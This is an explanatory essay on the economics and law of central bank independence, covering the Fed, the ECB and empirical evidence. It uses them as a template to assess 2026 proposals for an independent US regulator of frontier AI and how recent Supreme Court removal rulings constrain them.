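# Central bank independence as a template for an independent AI regulator

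## Why would a democracy take interest rates away from elected politicians?

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's currency and steers its interest rates. In many democracies, its officials set those rates without instructions from elected politicians, though politicians appoint the officials and write the law they work under. Some people now want a similarly independent regulator for artificial intelligence, because it too would have to make technical, unpopular decisions under pressure from politicians and a rich industry.

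Raising interest rates makes loans more expensive, so households and firms spend less. This slows price rises, but some people lose their jobs in the meantime. The economics blog Money and Banking, in *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015), notes that keeping inflation low takes a commitment that will sometimes be "highly unpopular". According to the classic economic argument, inflation comes out too high even when politicians look far ahead, understand the economy and want exactly what voters want. The argument therefore doesn't depend on politicians being too short-sighted for the job, though they may be.

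### Time inconsistency

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott used the example of houses on a flood plain to explain the problem. Suppose society is best off if nobody builds there, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere, and no dams or levees would be needed. But everyone can see that once enough houses are there, a sensible government will build levees rather than let the houses flood. So people build on the plain, and the government then builds the levees. Patents pose the same problem. A government does well to promise them in advance, but once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it.

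Economists call this time inconsistency. A policy that is best to announce in advance stops being best once others have acted on the announcement, so people don't believe the promise. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the reason to limit policymakers' discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil" but that discretion means doing what is best given today's situation, which depends partly on what people expect the government to do tomorrow. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that they got this result in a society of identical households. It is easier to see why citizens would complain about a greedy despot, or about a government caught between groups with conflicting goals.

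The monetary version arises because employers and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more people and output rises. Expected inflation has no such effect because wages already allow for it. A government that wants more jobs therefore has a reason to promise low inflation and then deliver slightly more. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked out what happens when the public understands this and forecasts inflation by working out which rate the government would choose.

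### The model, step by step

Write $y$ for output relative to its normal level, $\pi$ for inflation and $\pi^e$ for the inflation people expect, all in percent. Then

$$y = \pi - \pi^e + e,$$

where $e$ is a shock that averages zero, such as a jump in the price of oil (a negative $e$). Society's loss is

$$L(y-k)^2 + \pi^2.$$

$L$ is the weight on output, and $k$ is how far above its normal level politicians want output to be. Politicians can have a good reason for a positive $k$. Barro and Gordon argue that taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so normal output is lower than it ought to be.

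The order of moves matters. The public forms $\pi^e$, then the shock arrives, then the policymaker sees the shock and chooses $\pi$. (Barro and Gordon's own policymaker acts before seeing the shock, and cares about unemployment instead of output. The order used here gives monetary policy something useful to do, which will matter shortly.) By the time the policymaker acts, $\pi^e$ is a fact about the past. Minimising the loss with $\pi^e$ fixed gives

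$$\pi = \frac{L(\pi^e + k - e)}{1+L}.$$

The public knows this formula too. Averaging it over the possible shocks gives an equation for expected inflation, $\pi^e = L(\pi^e + k)/(1+L)$, whose solution is $\pi^e = Lk$. Putting that back in,

$$\pi = Lk - \frac{L}{1+L}\,e, \qquad y = \frac{e}{1+L}.$$

The part of inflation that depends on $e$ is useful because, when a bad shock hits, the policymaker lets prices rise somewhat and output falls by less than the full shock. The constant part, $Lk$, is the inflation bias, the extra inflation that results when the public expects a government to break its promise of low inflation. It brings no benefit, because the ambition $k$ does not appear in the expression for output, and output is at its normal level on average however much higher the government would like it to be.

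Suppose $L=1$ and $k=2$, and ignore shocks. If the public expects zero inflation and the government keeps its word, the loss is 4. If the government allows 1 percent inflation, output rises by 1 percent and the loss drops to 2, so it will break its word. A public that sees this coming expects 1 percent, and then the government's best choice is 1.5. If people expect 1.5, it is 1.75. Inflation settles at 2 percent, where the harm from a little more surprise inflation would equal the benefit from higher output. Output is back where it started and the loss is 8, twice what it would have been under a promise that people could trust. Urging the policymaker to keep prices stable doesn't help, because Barro and Gordon's policymaker is already choosing the best option available, given what people expect.

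The trap would exist even if surprise inflation created no jobs. Barro and Gordon point out that it also shrinks the real value of the government's debts, which makes it a tax on anyone holding money or bonds, and an attractive one in wartime.

Reputation partly solves this problem. With the numbers above, cheating leaves the government better off by 2 today but worse off by 4 in every later year in which people expect 2 percent inflation instead of zero. A patient government would therefore not cheat. In a companion paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) constructed an equilibrium of this sort. They found that inflation falls between its levels under the ideal rule and under full discretion, and is closer to the discretionary level the more heavily the policymaker discounts the future. A government facing an election in a few months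 presumably discounts it heavily.

### From a rule to a person

None of this is yet an argument for an independent central bank, and Kydland and Prescott didn't offer it as one. They wanted simple rules that are hard to change. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate monetary policy with a two-year delay before any new rule takes effect. Debelle and Fischer (1994) observe in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that a country with such a rule needs only technicians to apply it.

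A fixed rule of zero inflation eliminates $Lk$, but it also prevents the useful response to the shock $e$, and nobody knows how to write down in advance the right response to every event. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society instead appoint an official who gives more weight to low inflation, relative to output, than society does, and leave that person free to react. Such an official came to be known as a conservative central banker. *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (Rogoff, 2021) illustrates the problem with fixed rules using Milton Friedman's proposal to write a fixed growth rate of the money supply into the US constitution. Friedman did not foresee the changes in payment systems that later made the demand for money so unstable, and Rogoff thinks the amendment would have been a mistake.

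In the model, let the banker put weight $B$ on output, with $B$ smaller than $L$. Inflation and output follow the same formulas as before with $B$ in place of $L$, but society still judges the result by its own weight $L$. If the shock has variance $\sigma^2$, society's expected loss is

$$Lk^2 + B^2k^2 + \frac{L+B^2}{(1+B)^2}\,\sigma^2.$$

The terms are the cost of never reaching $k$, which no banker can do anything about, the cost of the inflation bias, and the cost of the shocks. With $L=1$, $k=2$ and a shock variance of 4:

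| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Cost of missing $k$ | Cost of the bias | Cost of shocks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's weight, $B=1$ | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Conservative banker, $B=0.25$ | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 6.97 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation, $B=0$ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Perfectly kept promise | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A perfectly kept promise would combine zero average inflation with the full response to shocks that society wants. No choice of $B$ achieves both. The best banker has a $B$ of about 0.31 and produces a loss of 6.94. Below that value, the inflation bias is already small, but more of each shock passes into output. The variance of output is 1 under the banker who shares society's weight, 2.56 under the conservative one and 4 under the zealot.

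In this table the zealot still produces a smaller loss than the unreformed government, 8 against 10, but that depends on the size of the shocks. If their variance rises from 4 to 16, the zealot's loss is 20, against 16 for a policymaker with society's own preferences, and the best $B$ rises to about 0.53. So some conservatism helps, but too much leaves the shocks unabsorbed. Rogoff's general result is that the ideal banker places a large but finite weight on inflation. The arrangement also works only if the banker can refuse the government's instructions. A government that could dictate the rate each month would go back to using its own $L$, and the public would know it.

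### Overrides and contracts

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) describes a way to keep the conservative banker's low average inflation without the banker's stubbornness in a crisis. The government can dismiss or overrule the banker, but doing so adds to its own loss. Suppose that the banker has $B=0.25$, expected inflation is held at 0.5 percent, and an override adds 4 units to the government's loss. After a mild shock of −1, setting inflation itself would reduce the government's loss by only about 2.2, so it leaves the banker alone. After a shock of −4, the banker would like inflation of 1.3 percent and the government would like 3.25, and the reduction would be about 7.6. The banker anticipates this and raises inflation to about 1.84 percent, just enough that an override is no longer worthwhile. (Strictly, the public would foresee this and expect slightly more than 0.5.)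 In equilibrium the government never uses its power, but the threat alone makes the banker respond more than proportionately to extreme events. Rogoff now puts considerable weight on escape clauses of this general kind, and thinks central banks' failure to invoke one quickly in 2008 made the recession deeper and longer.

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed correcting the bias directly by tying the banker's reward to actual inflation. The government appoints someone who shares society's preferences, $B=L$, and charges that person a fixed penalty for each percentage point of inflation. In the model the right penalty is $2Lk$, or 4 with the numbers above. It lowers average inflation to zero and, because the charge per point is the same whatever the shock, leaves the response to shocks unchanged. Society's loss, excluding the payment itself, is 6, the same as under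 the perfectly kept promise.

Robert Hall, in a published comment on Debelle and Fischer, compared the problem to criminal sentencing. The crime has already happened, so a judge deciding case by case will be too lenient. Rogoff's solution is to appoint tough judges, but they might convict the innocent. It is better to appoint a judge with ordinary values and correct the incentive. The weakness is that somebody has to know what the ordinary values are. Debelle and Fischer note that if the government doesn't know the central banker's real preferences, a penalty on inflation may produce less inflation than society wants. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, judged New Zealand's system the closest match to such a contract in practice, but added that nobody had really tested it yet. There, the governor of the central bank answered to the government for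 hitting an agreed inflation target.

New Zealand also illustrates a distinction that Debelle and Fischer introduced between goal independence and instrument independence. Goal independence is an agency's freedom to choose its own objective. Instrument independence is its freedom to choose how to reach an objective that elected politicians have set. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because it set interest rates itself but had to agree on the inflation target with the government. A central bank ordered to make the money stock grow by a given percentage would have neither kind.

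Debelle and Fischer conclude that the theory supports instrument independence but not goal independence. A central banker can only minimise a loss function that somebody has specified, and how much unemployment to accept for steadier prices depends on what the public wants. Debelle and Fischer worried that the "cult of central bank independence" was producing officials who thought too much about inflation and too little about recessions, and they wanted those officials to answer to elected representatives for the results.

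### Who binds the government?

Bennett McCallum rejected both the argument for an inflation bias and the contract proposed as its remedy. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argues that nothing forces a central bank to produce the bias. In the model, a banker who keeps society's weight on output but stops aiming for above-normal output, setting $k$ to zero, has no bias, responds fully to shocks and delivers a loss of 6 without a contract. The objection is fair. Hall admitted in the same comment on Debelle and Fischer that he had no satisfying explanation of why central banks weren't inflating as the theory predicted. Only data from many countries can settle whether independent banks deliver lower inflation.

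McCallum's other, more fundamental objection is that the inability to commit, if it is a real problem, is a problem for the central bank and the government taken together. Under Walsh's scheme, the government enforces the penalty on the banker. But once wages reflect an expectation of zero inflation, the government itself would be better off with 1 percent, so it has a reason to waive the fine, rewrite the banker's mandate or sack the banker. McCallum's *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* concludes that contracts between governments and central banks don't remove the underlying motive, which means that delegation only moves the promise from one office to another.

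The referees of Rogoff's 1985 paper raised much the same objection, calling an independent central bank a veil that the government could strip away whenever convenient. He answers that setting one up creates useful frictions. Giordani and Spagnolo explain in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* that these frictions come from political institutions, which can make it slow to renegotiate the delegation, reduce what a government gains by doing so, or rule it out.

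Slowness matters because a government gains from inflation only when it comes as a surprise. A finance minister who controls the interest rate can create that surprise in an afternoon. A government that must first amend the central bank's statute has to publish a bill, argue for it and win the votes, which gives employers and workers time to raise the inflation they allow for in the next wage bargain. By the time the law passes, little surprise is left to exploit. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay works by the same mechanism. In Lohmann's terms, McCallum in effect puts the cost of an override at zero, while his critics put it well above zero but short of infinite. The critics seem right about most legislatures, but less so about those where one party can change the law in a week.

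There is also a legal argument for independence. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020), Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, starts from the old principle that a government must ask the legislature for taxes. A president or prime minister who controlled the printing of money could inflate away debts instead, so Tucker argues that the elected executive is the last body that should hold this power. The legislature gives it to an agency, sets the agency's objective, and can take the power back. In *Central Bank Independence, Democracy, and Dollarization* (2002), Drazen also sees no conflict with democracy, because deciding to shield some choices from day-to-day pressure is itself a democratic decision.

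Tucker also complains that the literature after Kydland and Prescott assumes somebody will stick to the rule. His own explanation is that central bankers keep to the mandate if they care more about the esteem of the public and their peers than about popularity or their next job. People can award or withhold that esteem only if they can tell whether the officials have done what the legislature asked, so Tucker insists on an objective that outsiders can monitor, such as a published inflation target.

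## How are the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank insulated, and does it work?

An agency is insulated when legal and financial arrangements shield its decisions from outside pressure. A government that wants lower interest rates can try to pack the central bank with allies, dismiss officials who resist, cut the bank's budget or change the law that governs it. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets rates for the countries that use the euro, have defences against most of these tactics. The Fed's defences are in an ordinary statute, while the ECB's are in a treaty.

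### The Federal Reserve

The president nominates and the Senate confirms the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board for staggered 14-year terms, one of which expires every two years. If all governors served in full, a one-term president would fill two seats, and a two-term president would get a majority only in the final year. In practice governors leave early, so presidents make many more appointments than the 14-year terms imply. Levin and Skinner (2024) found in *Central Bank Undersight* that governors other than the chair had typically served about two years, and that only Alan Greenspan had completed a full term since the mid-1950s.

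Governors also have for-cause removal protection, so the president may dismiss them only for a stated reason such as misconduct, not over policy. This is meant to stop a president from threatening to fire anyone who votes for a rate rise. It protects the chair less, because the four-year term as chair is renewable and a chair who hopes for another has some reason to keep the president happy.

Congress controls most agencies through their annual budgets, but the Fed funds itself. It issues banknotes, on which it pays no interest, and holds bonds that do pay interest. It normally covers its costs from the difference and gives the rest to the Treasury. A committee chair in Congress who dislikes high interest rates therefore can't threaten the Fed's funding.

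A twelve-member committee sets interest rates. Its members are the seven governors on the Federal Reserve's Board and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents. Each regional bank's directors choose its president, so a White House that won over four governors would still be three votes short of a majority. But the Board must approve each regional president, and the Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2019 that the Board can also dismiss them at will. Levin and Skinner think that conclusion contradicts what Congress intended. If the lawyers are right, the regional presidents are a good defence against White House control only while most of the Board is independent.

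### The European Central Bank

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects the ECB's independence. Article 127 makes price stability the bank's primary objective, so a government can't demand that it put jobs first. The Fed's mandate, by contrast, covers both employment and prices. Article 130 forbids ECB officials to take instructions from governments or EU institutions, and forbids governments to try to influence them. Article 282 makes the bank independent in managing its own finances.

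Article 123 bans the ECB from lending to governments or buying bonds directly from them. Without such a ban, a finance ministry that couldn't borrow cheaply could order the central bank to print the money. But the ECB may still buy government bonds from investors, and the EU's Court of Justice approved large programmes of such purchases in 2015 and 2018. A heavily indebted government can benefit from these purchases and press for more of them.

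Under Article 283, the leaders of the member states appoint the six members of the Executive Board for a single eight-year term. Board members therefore don't need to seek reappointment, although they may still want a good job afterwards. They set interest rates together with the governors of the national central banks. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss a Board member, and only at the bank's request. National governors can appeal to the same court. When Latvia suspended its governor during a bribery investigation in 2018, the court annulled the suspension because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct.

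The treaty is also extremely hard to change because every EU member state has to agree to an amendment and ratify it, whereas Congress could rewrite the Federal Reserve Act with an ordinary law. An override, in Lohmann's sense, is therefore far harder in Europe, which makes the promise of low inflation more believable but leaves voters with little recourse if the mandate turns out to be bad. Neither the treaty nor the US statute defines stable prices. Both banks chose their own 2 percent targets, so both have some of the goal independence that Debelle and Fischer warned against.

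### Who holds them to account?

Accountability is an agency's duty to explain its decisions to elected bodies, courts or the public, and to face consequences for them. The Bank of England's version is the easiest to follow. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2 percent. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it and how long that will take. The first letter came in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 percent. A letter is a mild penalty, but anyone can see when one is due. In extreme circumstances, the government can also take over interest rates for a limited time with Parliament's approval, though no government has done so. This power is close to the override in Lohmann's model.

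The Fed reports to Congress twice a year, and its chair testifies. A 1978 law required it to state its plans for the growth of money and credit and explain any departure from them, but Congress repealed that requirement in 2000. The reports now need only discuss monetary policy and the economic outlook. Congress has also barred its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, from reviewing monetary policy decisions, although the office examines the performance of every other federal agency. A private firm audits the Fed, but it checks only that the accounts are accurate. Courts don't review monetary policy decisions either. In 1929 a federal appeals court called the idea of judges reviewing the Fed's interest rates "grotesque".

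Levin and Skinner argue that this oversight has become too weak for what the Fed now does, citing mainly its bond-buying during the pandemic. Between March 2020 and March 2022, the Fed bought about $4.6 trillion of government and mortgage bonds. The bonds paid low, fixed interest, but the Fed financed them with bank deposits and overnight borrowing, whose interest rates rise with its policy rate. It then raised the policy rate by more than 5 percentage points to fight inflation. The Fed loses $46 billion a year for each percentage point by which its financing cost exceeds the yield on the bonds. Its net worth fell below zero in March 2023, and its payments to the Treasury shrank. Levin and Skinner put the likely cost to taxpayers at more than $1 trillion. None of the four reports sent to Congress during the programme contained a cost-benefit analysis or an assessment of the risks.

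That figure leaves out whatever the country gained from cheaper borrowing during the pandemic, so it doesn't show that the purchases were a mistake. But the missing analysis is a failure of oversight that the Fed's insulation did not require. Levin and Skinner want Congress to examine such programmes afterwards, which would leave the Fed free to act first.

They also complain that dissent had disappeared. No governor voted against a rate decision between 2006 and 2023, and no regional president did so in 2021 either, even though inflation was accelerating. Congress therefore couldn't see what the officials disagreed about. Governors have since begun dissenting again, but this isn't clearly an improvement. All the governors who dissented in 2025 were appointed by President Trump and wanted lower rates, as he did, so an outsider can't easily tell whether their votes reflected conviction or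 loyalty.

ECB presidents normally appear before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year, as Article 284 allows, and present an annual report. The Parliament can ask questions, but it can't dismiss anyone, cut the budget or rewrite the mandate. The sharpest challenge came in May 2020, when Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the side effects of its government bond purchases against their benefits. The ECB released documents setting out its reasoning, and the German parliament accepted them. Levin and Skinner want roughly this kind of explanation from the Fed, and the ECB gave it without giving up control over any decision.

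### Do countries with independent central banks have lower inflation?

The best-known evidence is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. It scored each central bank on features such as who appoints its officials and whether it must finance the government. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks, and their inflation averaged about 3 percent a year. New Zealand and Spain, near the bottom of the ranking, averaged 7.6 and 8.5 percent. Growth and unemployment were unrelated to independence. Rogoff had predicted that a conservative central banker would make output less stable, but there was no sign of that either, so low inflation seemed to have no economic downside.

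A correlation across 16 countries can easily mislead, though. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation will probably support an independent central bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. Posen (1993), in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*, similarly argued that financial firms dislike inflation and, where they are politically strong, secure an independent central bank and defend its decisions. Once he accounted for this lobby's strength, independence no longer explained inflation. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, likewise found that independence mattered little compared with economic conditions such as openness to trade.

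Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* and found that independence is associated with lower inflation, even after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. But pooling can't remove a bias that most of the studies share. In *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited*, published the same year, they analysed more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005 and found a significant effect in only a minority.

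More recent work follows countries over time as their laws change. Romelli (2025) used reforms in 155 countries between 1972 and 2023 and found that greater legal independence makes monetary policy more disciplined and more credible, though large reforms take ten years to have their full effect on discipline. *Long Run Inflation*, a working paper on similar reforms, finds that the effect on inflation is much larger in the long run, and larger in developing countries. The gains may be modest. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), which reports on an ECB blog post, an average-sized reform raised credibility by 6 percent after ten years. Credibility here means how close inflation stays to the official target.

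Comparing a country's inflation before and after a reform gives better evidence than ranking countries, because the country's history and culture stay much the same. But governments choose when to reform. A government that has just decided to take inflation seriously may pass a central bank law and cut its deficit in the same year, which makes it hard to tell which of the two brought inflation down.

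### Independence on paper and in practice

Nearly all of these studies measure legal independence, which is itself hard to measure. Eijffinger and de Haan show in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that the standard indices differ strikingly on some banks. Legal independence is still spreading, with 35 increases and only 7 declines after 2016, according to IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, which cites work by Romelli. But a government can weaken a bank's independence without changing the law, by appointing a friend.

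*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) offers probably the best recent evidence on what happens when a central bank's insulation from politics fails. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell collected 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, read the news coverage of each, and classified 50 as politically motivated. All but five of those were in emerging markets. In economies where most changes were political, people expected long-run inflation to exceed the official target by about 1 percentage point, and by more than 2 points where nearly all were. Legal independence had no such relationship with expectations.

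To get closer to cause and effect, the study tracked each economy from the day the government announced a change of governor, and adjusted for trends already under way. After political changes, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose, and growth picked up for a while. Long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years, but only when the new governor was "unorthodox" (for example, willing to help finance the government). I trust that last result less because the label came from articles covering the governor's whole time in office.

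 A governor could therefore earn it through the very policies whose effects the study measures.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) studies pressure on officials who stay in their jobs. Presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 list more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials, including 160 for Nixon and 6 for Clinton. Many were not attempts at pressure, since a president may want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore built the analysis around a case with a known motive. In 1971 Nixon wanted looser monetary policy before the next year's election and pressured the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, who reportedly gave in. Drechsel's statistical model uses late 1971 as a reference point to separate political pressure from other reasons for contact.

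Ten extra contacts in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point at first and leave prices about 4 percent higher after several years. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over a decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. Output and unemployment don't improve. The model assumes that prices rise at first, which partly builds in the direction of the effect but not its size or persistence. Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which might have raised prices anyway. But when Drechsel modelled a general inflation shock from that year without the data on contacts, the effect on prices soon faded.

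The two studies agree about inflation but not about growth. Drechsel's explanation is that the public notices the pressure and expects more inflation, and in Barro and Gordon's model expected inflation does not raise output. If Bolhuis and colleagues are right that growth rises for a time, a government facing an election has more to gain from interfering.

Turkey is the extreme case. Its central bank law makes price stability the primary objective and lets the bank choose its own policy, but President Erdoğan, who believes high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate from 17 to 19 percent. The next governor had cut it to 14 percent by December 2021, and the lira lost more than 40 percent of its value against the dollar that year, which made imports much more expensive.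 Annual inflation rose from 16 percent in March 2021 to 85.5 percent in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere, but euro area inflation peaked at 10.6 percent that same month. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan allowed new officials to raise the rate to 50 percent, but inflation was still above 30 percent at the end of 2025.

The United States is far from this, but its president is now testing the Fed's protections. Trump has been trying to fire one of the governors, Lisa Cook, since August 2025, over alleged mortgage fraud from before she joined the Fed. Cook denies the allegation and says Trump is trying to remove her to get lower interest rates. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that she could stay in office while the case continues. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that Trump set up a committee in October to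 investigate her. Its members are his top economic adviser and two other officials he chose, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). In mid-November Cook was still in office and declined to appear before the committee, which will recommend whether there is cause to dismiss her.

Political pressure has not obviously changed monetary policy. In July the new chair, Kevin Warsh, promised to keep the Fed independent and bring inflation down. *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (ABC News, 2026) interpreted this as probably ruling out the rate cuts that Trump wanted. Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, has stayed on as a governor (Williams, *Who really controls the Fed board?*, 2026), which leaves Trump one fewer seat to fill. But it is still unsettled whether the allegation against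 Cook amounts to cause for removal. If it does, a president who wants lower rates could search any governor's past for grounds to dismiss them.

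## What independent AI bodies have been proposed, and can they be built?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic temporarily disabled both. The government also pressed Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which made significant changes to its Sol model before releasing it. Both companies considered the measures excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Mark Thomas, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. By then the companies, and apparently the government, wanted something more predictable than officials deciding case by case.

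Several proposals for a standing AI regulator came out over the next three months. Few of them copy a central bank outright.

### The proposals

The proposal that most closely copies the Fed is Fred Lumiere's *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (April 2026), which asks Congress to create a Federal AI Safety Commission. Like the Fed's Board, the commission would have seven members serving staggered 14-year terms. No party could hold more than four seats. The commissioners would elect their own chair, which Lumiere calls "one step beyond Federal Reserve independence". This fixes a weakness in the Fed's design, because a Fed chair who wants another term needs the president's goodwill. Companies would need the commission's certificate before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Lumiere also compares the commission's funding to the Fed's, but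 this comparison fits less well, because the Fed gets its money mainly from interest on its bonds, while the commission would get its money from fees on the companies it regulates.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, starts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) prefers five members to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. His commission could write rules, demand reports from companies and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He hasn't decided whether it should license models, which is arguably the most important question.

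*A Federal AI Authority*, part of Jason Poulos's campaign for a Massachusetts seat in Congress, proposes a regulator that could approve a frontier model, attach conditions, refuse it, or recall it later. Developers would have to justify release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. But the authority would also cover civil rights, elections, labour, health and the environment, and ban pricing by algorithm, a far wider range of duties than a central bank has.

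*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board. It would be modeled on the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the large economies discuss threats to the financial system. The Financial Stability Board has no direct power over any bank, and the proposed board would likewise work through national regulators. It would help countries coordinate, but it wouldn't shield any regulator from its own government.

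The plans with the most political support are based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by US stockbrokers, that writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deploying the models in the United States.

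Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a related plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a new body that would report to the SEC. By September, the plan had changed so that the body would report to a Treasury official, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. President Trump posted that month that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which suggests little enthusiasm for either version.

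Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, gives the most detailed design. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and he wants a similar independent majority. Developers would elect the industry members jointly, so no single company would be guaranteed a seat. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members.

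| Proposal | Members | Removal | Funding | Main powers | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumiere | Seven, confirmed by the Senate | For cause | Fees on frontier developers | Certify models before release | Congress, through an inspector general |
| Sunstein | Five, including a chair | For cause, if courts allow it | Perhaps AI companies | Rules, fines, emergency orders | Courts |
| Poulos | Commission with fixed, staggered terms | For cause, if courts allow it | Tax on developers, computing power and data centres' energy and water | Approve, restrict or recall models | No White House review of its decisions |
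| Hassabis | Independent technical experts | Left open | AI industry | Test models before release | Federal government |
| Bessent | Left open | Left open | Left open | Vet the safety of models | SEC, later a Treasury official |
| Thomas | Independent majority, the rest elected by developers | Only by the board itself | Charge on computing providers | Rules, audits, tests before deployment | Office in the Commerce Department |

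### Two rulings on one day

Lumiere designed his commission to satisfy the case law of April 2026. Eleven weeks later the Supreme Court changed it.

The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president, but for ninety years Congress made the heads of many agencies hard to fire, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices. In 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. She lost 6–3 at the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

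Chief Justice Roberts reasoned for the majority that officials who carry out the law use the president's power, and that the president must be able to fire them because he answers to voters for how they use it. The 1935 ruling had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC as an agency that assisted Congress and the courts and used no executive power, a view Roberts calls "almost fictional". Under the new test, an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The FTC does this when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties.

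Roberts also argues that voters should know whom to blame if an agency does badly. He adds that shielding an agency from the president often makes it more subservient to Congress, citing an article Elena Kagan wrote before she became a justice. Kagan joined Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which argues that citizens and companies have long made plans expecting some government decisions to depend on expertise and law, and not only on political favour.

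The same day, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that the Fed could keep its for-cause removal protection. The majority relied on history. The founders had watched paper money collapse during the Revolutionary War, and Alexander Hamilton warned that even the suspicion of political manipulation could destroy a national bank's credit. Congress therefore put the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, under directors who answered only to private shareholders, and later did the same with the Second Bank. The majority wrote that the Fed "follows in this lineage".

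This history is weak support for such a large exception. Justice Thomas objects that the early banks neither officially set monetary policy nor regulated other banks. Justice Barrett points out that the government hadn't even challenged the Fed's protection, and asks how history can support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. *Cook* was also an interim ruling. It requires the president to give governors notice and a chance to respond before dismissing them, and sets a "substantial threshold" for cause without defining it.

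### Why neither ruling leaves room for a Fed for AI

Certifying a model, fining its developer and ordering a recall are all ways of enforcing the law against a private company. After *Slaughter*, the president could therefore dismiss at will the members of the commissions proposed by Lumiere, Sunstein and Poulos. Sunstein, who wrote after the ruling, thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could make his commission independent.

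A new exception would probably need its own historical precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads the two decisions as suggesting that the Court would look for precedents from the founding era, and software licensing has no obvious one. The votes also suggest that history would matter. Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined both majorities, and the other three justices who protected the Fed would have protected the FTC too. With the present justices, an exception for AI would almost certainly need both men's votes, and Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Cook* bases the Fed's status on a "distinct historical tradition".

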